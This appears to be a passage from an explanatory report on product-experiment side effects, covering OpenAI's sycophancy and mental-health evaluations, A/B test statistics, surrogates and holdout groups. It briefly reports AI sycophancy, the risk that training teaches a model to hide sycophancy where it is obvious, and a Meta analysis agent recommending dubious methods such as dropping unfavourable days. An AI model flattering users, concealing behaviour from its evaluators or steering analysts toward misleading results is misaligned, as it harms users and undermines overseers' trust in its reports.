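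The first published sycophancy score came three months later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report accompanying that model. OpenAI had rated answers to typical conversations for sycophancy and used the rating as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor 0.052. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, but a model trained against a sycophancy rating may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the rating detects. Adler had told Goldman in May that training might teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

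Sycophancy was only part of the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 51% of the emotional reliance cases and 27% of the mental health cases, compared with 98% and 93% for the October version. OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, so the August scores do not represent ordinary use. But they show how much a launch review could miss even after the sycophancy reform.

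OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) made both tests part of the standard safety testing for future models. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, or 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Such judgements are not clear-cut, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the answers they rated. Outsiders have little information for judging the tests. The developer Simon Willison complained that the next system card gave "vanishingly little detail" about what they covered.

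It is less clear whether a bad result can stop a launch. In November 2025 OpenAI described the two tests as part of its "pre-deployment safety review", but that description doesn't include the score a model needs. A launch in August 2026 shows how OpenAI has handled a poor result. By then it was simulating long conversations with difficult users and measuring the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's new default models, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced.

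| Subject of the simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

In the self-harm conversations, the share of messages that broke the rules tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant. It released the model anyway, pointing out that undesirable answers had not increased in online experiments, and said it would look into the discrepancy after launch.

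This looks like the situation the 2025 promise was meant for, in which an imperfect measurement shows a possible problem and the test on users does not. In OpenAI's partial defence, the online experiments counted bad answers rather than likes, and the new model still did better on self-harm than the May 2026 version, which had scored 0.852. But experiments on ordinary traffic are poor at detecting rare failures. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking, which is 50 in a sample of 100,000. If a model answered 2% of those badly, the sample would contain one bad answer. If that rate tripled, it would contain three, and the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI did not report the size of its experiments alongside the result.

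Sycophancy has become less visible in these reports. The August 2026 card has sections on disallowed content, mental health, jailbreaks and hallucinations, but none on sycophancy, though OpenAI may well test for it without publishing the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results on emotional reliance for users under 18. It also describes "blocking" evaluations, which apply before OpenAI's own staff may use a model widely, but these guard against the model acting outside its authority. OpenAI has done better on its promise to communicate, since its *Deployment safety* page now lists separate reports even for monthly updates.

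### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness. But the statement also says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

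People may return to a chatbot because they have become attached to it. A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so heavy use did not necessarily cause these outcomes, but either way it did not indicate that people were doing well.

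In October 2025, two months after the statement, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

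## How do many small changes add up to side effects nobody chose?

In 2023 Google ran 16,871 experiments on live search traffic and launched 4,781 changes to its search engine, about 13 a day, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. If each experiment lasted two weeks, roughly 650 would have been running at any moment. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says They Launch Thousands Of Updates Every Year* quotes Google's John Mueller as expecting a similar number of launches the following year.

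Like Google, other large platforms run many experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with staff from 15 online platforms, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com has reported more than 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta "hundreds of thousands", though companies may count experiments differently.

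Google also says that its most experienced engineers and data scientists review every proposed change. But they review changes one at a time, and whoever approves the 300th change of the year has no particular reason to ask how the previous 299 have together affected the product. At a 2026 roundtable, experimentation specialists from companies including Netflix, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic raised the problem that "local wins can create global losses". Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussion in *From More to Better* and add that cumulative effects remain hard to measure. They expect AI to increase the number of ideas that companies test, while live traffic and reviewers' time stay scarce.

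Sensible decisions about single changes can add up to a worse product for several reasons. Each change may do too little harm for a test to detect, and a company that selects changes on one metric may keep choosing harmful ones without knowing it. Every launch also changes the baseline the company uses to judge the next one, and some changes have effects together that they don't have alone.

### Harms too small to detect

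An A/B test measures a change's effect plus some luck, because the two groups of users are never exactly alike. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. Analysts usually call a result statistically significant, meaning probably not due to luck alone, when it is at least about twice the standard error. If the standard error for user satisfaction is 0.1%, a measured drop has to be at least about 0.2% to count as significant.

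If a change lowers satisfaction by 0.016%, the test will show a significant drop 3.6% of the time. A change with no effect would show one 2.5% of the time, so the team learns almost nothing from the result. To detect a drop this small 80% of the time, the test would need about 300 times as many users. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, a paper based on tests at Netflix, that even the largest companies can't do this routinely because they have to divide a limited number of users among many parallel tests.

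Undetected losses can add up because companies select changes on a target metric, and that selection can favour changes that cause such losses. If companies launched changes at random, undetected gains would tend to cancel out the losses.

### What a launch rule selects

Say a company tests many changes, each of which has some effect on a target metric, such as visits, and some effect on satisfaction. Both kinds of effect follow a normal distribution around zero, so half of all ideas help and half hurt. The correlation between the two effects is r, and the effects on satisfaction have a standard deviation of s. The company launches every change whose true effect on the target is positive, and ignores satisfaction. Then:

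expected effect on satisfaction per launch = r × s × √(2/π)

The last term, about 0.80, is the average of the positive half of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. Launched changes therefore raise the target by about 0.80 standard deviations on average. For each standard deviation gained on the target, satisfaction moves by r standard deviations on average, which gives the formula.

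With r = −0.1 and s = 0.2%, each launch lowers satisfaction by 0.016% on average, a loss that was nearly undetectable in the test above. After 300 launches, the total loss is about 4.8% if the effects add up. These numbers are illustrative, and no company has published its own r or s in this form.

The conflict between the two metrics is very weak in this example. About 47% of the launched changes improve satisfaction and 53% reduce it, so someone reviewing the launches one by one would see close to an even split. The sum of 300 effects has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so roughly one company in twelve would end up with more satisfied users despite the rule. But the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of launches, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so a company that launches more changes is less likely to avoid a loss by luck.

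The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The average idea is neutral.** If the team's ideas raised satisfaction by 0.016% on average before any selection, the loss would disappear.
- **The company knows the true effect on the target.** In practice it has only a noisy estimate, which makes the selection less strict. Chou and colleagues derive a general version of the formula that allows for this. If the noise in the target is as large as the true effects, the cost falls to 0.011% per launch, or 3.4% over 300.
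- **Effects add up and last.** For changes this small, it makes little difference whether one adds the percentages or compounds them. It would matter more if the changes overlapped or their effects faded.
- **The correlation is negative.** With r = +0.1, the same rule would raise satisfaction by 4.8%. The evidence from Facebook suggests that the correlation may be negative for political content, but it need not be for a product such as a map or a music player.

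The company in the example also has no guardrail metric for satisfaction. Suppose it adds one and blocks any change that shows a significant drop. The outcome then depends on how precisely it can measure satisfaction.

| Guardrail on satisfaction | Average effect per launch | Total after 300 launches |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.016% | −4.8% |
| Standard error of 1% | −0.013% | −4.0% |
| Standard error of 0.1% | +0.049% | +14.7% |

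The guardrail in the last row works even though a test with a standard error of 0.1% can't detect the average loss of 0.016%. The effects of individual changes vary by much more than that, so the guardrail catches many of the worst. It blocks about a fifth of the changes that would otherwise have launched, and the rest do more good than harm. A company that measures satisfaction this well in every test therefore faces little risk from this kind of drift.

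The middle row is probably more realistic for anything a company learns from surveys, because few users answer them. The first row may apply to outcomes that take months to appear, such as regret or dependence. This kind of drift is mainly a risk to outcomes that a company measures badly or not at all.

### A baseline that moves

After each launch, the next control group uses the changed product. By the 300th launch in the example, satisfaction is nearly 4.8% lower than at the start, but it is lower in both groups, so even a test that measures the effect of the 300th change perfectly doesn't show the total decline.

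A guardrail has the same limitation if it compares each change only with the current product. A company that tolerates a drop of 0.1% per launch can lose 1% in ten launches and another 1% in the next ten without breaking its own rule, because the rule doesn't limit the total drop.

Staff may notice that average satisfaction is falling over the year, but they will have trouble explaining it. The news, the season, competitors and new kinds of users also affect the average, and the least satisfied people may have left and stopped answering surveys. Measuring the combined effect of the product changes requires a group of users who still have the old product. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes how, to create such a group, Netflix periodically holds back a series of improvements to its recommendations from a small fraction of its members.

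### Why the gains look too large

Small losses go unnoticed, and companies also tend to overestimate their gains. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes that have no effect, with a standard error of 0.1% on its target metric, and launches those that show a statistically significant gain. About 25 will pass by chance, with an average apparent gain of 0.23%. If the company adds these up, it will report a total gain of 5.8% even though the product hasn't improved.

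Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It results from the noise in test scores discussed earlier, where a change that scored 10 was worth only 5 on average. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* that picking the best-looking option favours options that were lucky in the test, so the winner will usually do less well afterwards. The exaggeration matters because executives who believe that a year of launches raised visits by 6% may accept side effects that they would refuse for a 3% rise.

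In 2018, Minyong Lee and Milan Shen of the home-rental company Airbnb studied how this problem affects company totals. According to *MUSE* (2025), they found that adding up the effects of only the significant experiments can inflate the estimate of overall impact. They proposed a way to estimate this inflation and subtract it from the sum. Researchers have since worked on individual results and on other ways of estimating totals.

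Chou and colleagues show that running more experiments doesn't reduce the bias, and only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The bias shrinks only as the number of users in each experiment grows. Their remedy is to split the users in each test into several parts, choose the winner using all parts but one, and measure its effect on the part left out. Luck that helped a change win in one set of users won't help it in the other. The corrected figure is slightly too low, because it reflects choices made with less data than the company really had. When they applied the method to 123 past tests at Netflix, the uncorrected totals were consistently too high.

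Researchers at Meta instead shrink each estimate towards zero. The simplest method multiplies every result from equally noisy tests by the same factor, but this shrinks the few excellent changes too much. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) let the factor depend on the result. If true effects and noise both typically measure about 0.1%, their formula cuts an apparent gain of 0.2% to 0.11%, but a gain of 1% only to 0.96%. They tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new users. Compared with using the first result unadjusted, it reduced the average error in predicting the second by 21%, while uniform shrinkage reduced it by 12%. The improvement is useful, but most of the error remains, and some of that comes from noise in the repeat tests.

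Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations and found that none was best in every case. The uncorrected estimate does best when one option is clearly better, while methods that split the data do better when the options are nearly equal. They warn that a correction can make an estimate so uncertain that a manager can't tell whether a change is worth launching.

The winner's curse can hide side effects as well as exaggerate gains. People who use a product a lot are often also happier with it. If the test group happens to contain more of them, both visits and satisfaction will look better than they should, and the company is more likely to launch the change. In the earlier example, the true effects on each metric have a standard deviation of 0.2%, and the measurements have a standard error of 0.1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the value Chou and colleagues use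 in their simulations, and the company launches whatever shows a gain in visits, each launch lowers satisfaction by an average of 0.014%, but the measured effect averages zero. After 300 launches, satisfaction has fallen by 4.3%, although the measured effects add up to no change.

Analysts can add to the exaggeration by searching for favourable results. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Such searches used to take hours of an analyst's time, but Meta now has an AI agent that answers questions about experiments in seconds. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent recommended dubious methods in a number of sessions, such as dropping the results from unfavourable days. Some employees had requested this kind of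 help, for example by asking whether a change had a significant effect in any seven-day period. Meta now audits completed sessions for such requests, and Daley and colleagues argue that launch decisions should rest on metrics and a test duration fixed in advance.

### How often do experiments interact?

So far this section has treated each change as having the same effect whatever else the company launched. But changes can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions*, an August 2023 article by the company's experimentation team, gives the example of one test that turns an advertisement's text red and another that turns its background red. Either change might work well alone, but users who get both can't read the advertisement.

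Microsoft looked for such cases in four major products, each of which runs hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For each product, it took every pair of tests running on one day and checked, for every metric, whether one test's effect depended on which version of the other the user had. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found no interactions in three products, and in the fourth it found them in about 1 in 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric. In none of those was a change's effect significantly positive with one version of the other test and significantly negative with the other version.

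This is good evidence that interactions rarely lead a company to the wrong decision about a single launch, which is what Microsoft wanted to find out. It is weaker evidence about the combined effect of many launches. Microsoft acknowledges that it could have missed small interactions, such as an effect of 10% for some users and 11% for others. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of launches, so 300 launches form 44,850 pairs. If each pair lowered satisfaction by an extra 0.0001%, which no test could detect, the total would be about 4.5%. But this assumes that interactions lower satisfaction on average. If they were as often positive as negative, they would almost entirely cancel out, and Microsoft gives no evidence that either is more common.

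Two tests are more likely to interact when they affect the same part of a product. At Spotify, more than 300 teams run over 10,000 experiments a year. The company says that detectable interactions are rare between tests on different screens or algorithms, but more likely when two tests change the ranking of the home feed. The effect of a new ranking weight depends on which items are available to rank, and another team may be changing that selection. Spotify therefore groups experiments by the area of the product they share.

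LinkedIn has published a case where the interaction was large. A product team was running two experiments at once on a page that leads users towards a paid subscription, one testing new layouts and the other testing different messages. Analysed alone, the best layout appeared to raise the conversion measure by 26.2%, but that figure averaged over users who saw five different versions of the message, a mixture that would end at launch. Hosseini (2026), in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, separated the groups and found that the layout raised the measure by 48.6% among users with the original message. Adding the best new message brought the combined gain to 96.0%, less than the sum of the two separate gains from the same analysis. LinkedIn transformed the measure for confidentiality, so the percentages show the pattern rather than the real size of the effects.

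Separate analysis understated a benefit here, but it could hide harm in the same way. One change can also affect how many people encounter another. In two LinkedIn notification experiments, 21% of people who got the first test's new version went on to encounter the second test, compared with 4% of the first test's control group. Hosseini agrees that most interactions are small. These cases don't show how common large ones are, because LinkedIn's teams choose which overlapping experiments to analyse together.

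### Changes to a single model

Microsoft's reassuring result probably does not apply to changes in how a company trains one model. Two changes to a model's training alter the same parameters, and each can influence every answer the model gives, whereas two interface changes may affect different screens. Reward signals are also combined into one score, so one can weaken the influence of another, as may have happened in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

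Interactions between training changes are also harder to find. With ten interface tests, the software can assign each user to one of 1,024 combinations with little extra work, and analysts can search the results for interactions later. Doing the same for ten training changes would take 1,024 separately trained models. Developers can realistically test each change alone and then the combined model, but if the combined model behaves badly, those tests won't show which changes were responsible.

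However, a company that combines its changes into one model, as a chatbot developer does, tests them together before launch, which the company with 300 separate launches in the earlier example never does. The chatbot developer can therefore catch a bad combination within a release if one of its metrics covers the harm.

There is little published evidence on this difference. Microsoft did not report separate results for interface changes and changes to models. In one LinkedIn case, three machine-learning models ran at the same time on almost the same users. The company's standard reports credited the three equally, but the joint analysis credited one with about twice as much as the standard reports had implied. The case shows that separate tests of models can mislead, but not how often they do.

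Recommender systems pose a further difficulty because they learn from what users do. Suppose a new algorithm shows people more recent videos, and they watch more of them. If the old algorithm trains on the same data, it will learn to recommend recent videos too. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) uses an example like this to explain "symbiosis bias", in which two algorithms under test influence each other through shared data. The control group then no longer shows how the product would have been without the change, and in this example the test would probably understate the change's effect. Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of the bias in a large test on a recommender system used worldwide. A company can reduce the bias by training each algorithm only on its own users' data, but then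 both have less to learn from, and neither performs quite as it would after a launch.

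## Can experiments reveal side effects that take months to appear?

Even a test that isolates the effect of one change usually ends too early to show whether the effect lasts. Sigerson and colleagues report that most experiments at 13 organisations that pooled their experience in 2019 ran for two weeks or less. Companies care about results over a quarter or a year, but they can't wait that long to judge each of thousands of changes, so they predict the long-run effect from the short-run one.

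### What a surrogate has to assume

A surrogate is a short-run measure used to predict a change's long-run effect. The simplest is the early result on the metric the company cares about. If a change raises visits by 1% in the first two weeks, the team assumes visits will still be 1% higher in six months, or adjusts the figure by a factor learned from older tests. A surrogate index combines several early measures into one prediction. Netflix built such a combined metric from past experiments, and Chou and colleagues report that the company adopted it and has since computed it for 257 tests.

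Suppose that in past tests, a gain in visits during the first two weeks was usually half as large after six months. A new change raises early visits by 2%, so the team predicts a lasting gain of 1%. The prediction is right only if the change affects later visits entirely through early ones, which statisticians call the surrogacy assumption. If the change worked by making headlines more misleading, it might also reduce users' trust, which might lower visits by 1.6% after six months without affecting them in the first two weeks. Visits would then fall by 0.6% in the long run, even though the team measured early visits without error.

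The past tests also have to resemble the new one. A surrogate learned from tests of notifications may mislead in tests of ranking, and it can stop predicting long-term effects once teams try to improve it directly. A participant in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper gave an example of the second problem. In past tests, activity after seven days may have correlated with activity after 60 days. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will be active on day seven, but this no longer means that they will stay.

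Companies often learn the link between early and later behaviour from ordinary usage data. This is risky because people with a lot of free time use an app heavily both now and in six months, even if early use doesn't cause later use. Past experiments are a better source, but a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and many companies have too few. An elaborate index can also look more certain than it is, because its margin of error accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for wrong assumptions. The participants mostly preferred simple surrogates, partly because managers want to know why a number moved.

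A further difficulty is that a product change, such as a new feature, keeps affecting users after the test. They may tire of it, or need months to learn what it is good for. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that researchers developed the usual surrogate methods for treatments that end, such as job training programmes. Huang and colleagues therefore predict one period at a time, using the predicted behaviour in each period as the starting point for the next. In two long experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with over a million users, this reduced the average bias by 59.8% compared with simpler forecasts.

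Short tests also miss many occasional users. Someone who opens an app once a month has about a one in four chance of appearing in a one-week test, while daily users are almost certain to be in it. If a change annoys occasional users more than regular ones, the test will understate the damage.

### How often do short tests get the direction wrong?

Sigerson and colleagues' paper, published in August 2026, summarises what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. They largely agreed that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-run ones. The paper cites a 2012 Microsoft report as public evidence for this. Microsoft staff could not find any experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. Participants also suspected that the published literature exaggerates the problem, because reversals make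 more interesting papers.

The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 changes to personalisation algorithms from 200 tests. They compared the conclusion reached after 63 days with the one predicted from the first 14 days. The two matched about 95% of the time. Relying on the early predictions would never have led Netflix to launch a change that had a significantly negative effect after two months.

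The figure of 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no significant effect" after two months would have been right about 79% of the time. For every 100 changes that the two-month results justified launching, a company relying on the early prediction would have launched 65, along with about 17 others whose gains were not significant at two months. Zhang and colleagues still think the shorter test is better, because a company could run up to four times as many tests and would need only about 53% more to make up for the missed launches.

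That seems reasonable for Netflix's purposes, but it provides little evidence about slow side effects. The outcome was an average over all 63 days, so the first 14 days made up more than a fifth of the result they were meant to predict. Some effects also take much longer than two months to develop. The table below lists five cases. Cunningham and colleagues trace the first two to their origins, Sigerson and colleagues cite company staff for the next two, and the last comes from *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

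| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes many quality terms from some users' ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watching time down 0.5% after three weeks | Loss recovered by three months, followed by a gain |
| Facebook sends only notifications it considers relevant | Time spent falls at first | Time spent higher after a year |
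| Pinterest adds notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora plays one more advertisement per hour | Listening down about 0.6% in the first month | Listening down 2.1% after 21 months |

The first three are reversals, in which a short test favoured the version with more clickbait, more trashy videos or more interruptions. The evidence is rather thin, because the later Facebook result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, the YouTube result from an executive quoted in a 2017 book, and the notification result from a blog by Meta's own analysts. The summaries by Cunningham, Sigerson and their colleagues give no margin of error for any of these results. But an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing suggests how such a reversal can happen. When Bing deliberately made results less relevant for some users, they at first put more effort into rephrasing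 their searches, which a company could mistake for engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

### An effect can grow without changing direction

The Pandora experiment is the best documented of the five. Pandora, an internet radio service, assigned almost 35 million listeners to a control group or to one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months from 2014 to 2016. The group with the most advertising heard 84% more advertisements per hour than the group with the least. More advertising reduced listening from the start, so the effect never changed direction. But it kept growing for 12 to 15 months, and was eventually about three times as large as after a month or two.

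That growth could change a launch decision. If Pandora had used a guardrail that allowed a 1% loss of listening, adding one advertisement per hour would have passed after a month, when the loss was about 0.6%, and failed after 21 months, when it was 2.1%. About 40% of the final loss came from people who had stopped listening altogether.

Effects on different metrics also settle at different speeds. More advertising led some listeners to pay for the ad-free version. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on subscriptions stabilised in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore have shown the whole gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

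Goli and colleagues also checked whether Pandora could have learned this from ordinary data, without an experiment. Several standard statistical methods gave biased estimates. Some suggested that more advertising would reduce subscriptions, but the experiment showed that it increased them.

### Why rare reversals still matter

The workshop participants named three situations in which reversals are more common: changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments. Many of the side effects in this field arise in the first situation. If 1% of launches reverse, a company with 300 launches a year makes three such mistakes. Those three would hardly affect its average success rate, but if they all let more clickbait or false content into the feed, they could matter more to users than many of the other launches.

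Nobody knows the true rate. Participants acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce, because companies reserve long experiments for their most important changes and usually stop experiments that start very badly. A change that reduces usage at first but would help later may therefore be dropped before the benefit appears. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos could have ended after three weeks if the company had used an ordinary launch rule based on watch time.

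A second limit is that companies may define the long-run outcome as continued use. Sigerson and colleagues' standard problem is to predict daily active users six months ahead from seven days of engagement. A company with a perfect surrogate for that outcome would still approve a change that left people worse off but kept them coming back, as in the earlier model of the impulsive and reflective user. Predicting long-run satisfaction would require long experiments that measured satisfaction, and companies have few of those.

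Such experiments also have to be large. Cunningham and colleagues report that even major changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Effects this small could still matter across a billion people, so a company that finds no significant change in well-being after two weeks has learned very little.

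### How holdout groups work

A holdout group is a set of users whom a company exempts from product changes for a long period so that it can compare them with other users. In the two main designs, the company withholds either a single feature, such as personalised ranking, while updating everything else, or all changes made to the product over a period such as six months or a year.

Assignment to the holdout group has to be random and permanent. Meta does this with a hash, a calculation that turns each user's ID into a number that is effectively random but always the same for that user. The company can then place everyone whose number falls in a certain range in the holdout group. The same calculation assigns new users when they join, so the group includes both newcomers and people who have been in it for years.

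Withholding many changes from one group of users can measure the combined effect of those changes. In the earlier example, 300 launches lowered satisfaction by 4.8% in total, but the average loss per launch was too small for any single test to detect. A holdout group would show the total clearly, even with a standard error of 1%. The comparison includes slow effects and interactions between changes. It also avoids the winner's curse, as long as nobody uses the same comparison to decide what to launch. However, it does not show which of the 300 changes caused the loss.

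Companies also use holdouts to judge their staff. Cunningham and colleagues describe team goals that run for six to twelve months. Companies measure the results by comparing users who have a team's new features with a holdout group on visits, posts viewed or quality. If the goal covers only visits, the same holdout group could reveal a fall in satisfaction, but someone would have to ask the users. Instagram did this in 2020 and found that recent changes had reduced the severity of the bullying that users reported, but not how common it was.

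### Twitter's and Meta's long holdouts

Twitter's chronological holdout group began in 2016 as a random 1% of users worldwide. Four years later it still contained nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used it to measure how much the ranked feed increased the reach of politicians' posts. In six of seven countries, ranking favoured the largest mainstream party of the right over its counterpart on the left. In the United Kingdom it increased the reach of Conservative legislators' posts by 176% and that of Labour legislators' posts by 112%. The paper found no significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians.

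The holdout could answer this question, which a two-week test of visits or clicks could not, because Twitter had kept it long enough for researchers to measure something new. However, people in the holdout group still saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this spillover made the two groups more alike, so the true effects of ranking were probably larger than those they measured. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the feed under study kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

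Meta has withheld advertisements from the Facebook feeds of 0.5% of users since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this group to estimate how much advertising reduces Facebook's value to its users. In 2022, the researchers offered 53,083 people in 13 countries a random sum between $5 and $100 to stay off Facebook for a month, and paid a small random sample of those who accepted and stayed off. The median user without advertisements wanted $31.95 and the median user with them wanted $31.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

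Yet users with advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. A company that judged the experiment by time spent would have seen a clear loss, while the survey of value showed none. The survey does not rule out a loss to users, because its margin of error allows for one of about $3 a month. That is close to the $3.18 that Facebook earned per user per month worldwide, though it earned more in Europe and North America. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research.

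If advertising had driven away the people who disliked it most, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would have surveyed only the more tolerant users. They found little sign of this, since the median user in both groups had been on Facebook for more than 11 years and the medians differed by only 11 days. A second limit, which is harder to check, is that the experiment shows only what happens when one person stops seeing advertisements while almost everyone else continues to see them. If Facebook removed them for everyone, its income, its content and the prices of advertised goods might all change.

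### Keeping the comparison fair

Both of these holdouts withheld one feature. Freezing an entire product is harder because software that nobody maintains gets worse. If a ranking model was last trained a year ago, its training data includes nothing about this year's news or newly popular authors. The holdout group would have a bad experience for reasons unrelated to the company's launches, and a year of mediocre changes would look like progress. Retraining the old model on current data would help, but much of that data would come from people using the new product, so the new product would still have some influence on the holdout group.

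Earlier versions of a product also have lasting effects on its users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* describes an experiment in which switching off the ranked feed did not undo its influence, because the feed had led people to follow conservative activist accounts whose posts they kept seeing. Users who enter a holdout group today likewise keep the contacts and habits they acquired before, so a year-long comparison can measure the effects of that year's changes but not those of the previous ten years.

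The holdout group must be large enough to detect changes in surveys, which few people answer. Suppose 60% of users say they are satisfied, and a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. It needs about 19,000 answers from the holdout group, assuming it surveys many more people outside it. If one in a hundred invited users answers, it has to invite 1.9 million. That is about 0.5% of users on a platform with 400 million, but nearly a fifth on one with 10 million. The response rate may be lower than one in a hundred, since Meta invited 9.6 million people to get its 53,083 usable answers.

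### The proposal to require holdouts

Moehring and colleagues, a working group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, want the law to require platforms to run holdout experiments continuously, each for at least 12 months. Every year the platform would start a new group of users and freeze the version of the product they see. It would have to publish aggregate results, and an independent auditor would check the experiment annually.

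The published results would include at least the share of each group still using the platform daily at various points in the year, surveys of good and bad experiences, and measures of broader outcomes such as well-being or conflict. The holdout group would have to resemble the user base in age, region and activity where the platform has that data. Moehring and colleagues also recommend including extra users from groups at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users, so that the experiment can detect harm to them that would not show up in an average.

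Publishing the results is expected to change what companies aim for. A platform would want to show that people who received its changes were more satisfied than those who did not, and it could show this without revealing the changes. But it would also have a motive to neglect the frozen version used by the holdout group so that the new version looked better. The auditor would therefore examine both versions and the make-up of the holdout group.

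This would be a real advance on two-week tests, but it could still miss side effects. Platforms would define the broader outcomes themselves, and might choose ones that their changes seldom affect. A year may also be too short. Facebook users whose feeds used fewer quality terms were less active after two years, but the published summaries do not give the timing of the reversal, so the worse feed might still have looked better at 12 months. And when effects on well-being are small, tests will often find "no significant difference", which a company could present as proof of safety. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set a useful example by stating the smallest difference they were likely to detect, $3.18 a month.

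**Cost** is the more practical of the two main objections. The lost revenue can be small. If a year of changes raises revenue per user by 5%, exempting 0.5% of users costs a company 0.025% of its revenue. Maintaining an old version of the product is probably the greater burden, since engineers have to keep it working while everything around it changes. Participants in the 2026 workshop cited engineering complexity, maintenance and withholding a better experience as drawbacks, but agreed that being able to check a surrogate often justified at least some long experiments. This would be hardest for smaller platforms, which need to exempt a larger share of their users and have fewer engineers.

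**Ethics** is a harder problem, because some users in holdout groups go without improvements for a year or more, and most never learn that they are in one. Facebook's experiment with quality terms exposed people to more clickbait and more ad-filled sites. No ethics board reviewed the study that withheld ads from some Meta users, though its holdout spared people something many find annoying.

Moehring and colleagues propose an exception for changes designed specifically to reduce direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, without increasing engagement or revenue. Platforms could give these changes to everyone, which protects the holdout group but prevents the experiment from measuring the changes' own side effects.

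For most other changes, the objection assumes that the company already knows they are improvements, when it usually has only a few weeks of usage data. Users outside the holdout group also take a risk, since they receive hundreds of changes whose long-run effects nobody has measured, and they have no more say than the exempt users. The case for withholding a change weakens as evidence of its benefits accumulates, so a fair rule would probably let an independent reviewer end a holdout early if the exempt users were clearly being harmed.

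## How can a company check which goal its own system serves?

A holdout group can show that a year of launches left users less satisfied, but not which goal those launches served. People inside the company can look for that goal directly, because they can read the ranking weights, launch records and bonus rules, and can change the system to see what happens. They need several kinds of check, because a weight in a file, a launch rule and a behaviour a model learned in training leave different evidence.

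### Following the objective on paper

The easiest check is to write down what each part of the company is aiming for and compare them. For the imaginary social network described earlier, which promises good conversation but pays its teams for visits, the record might look like this.

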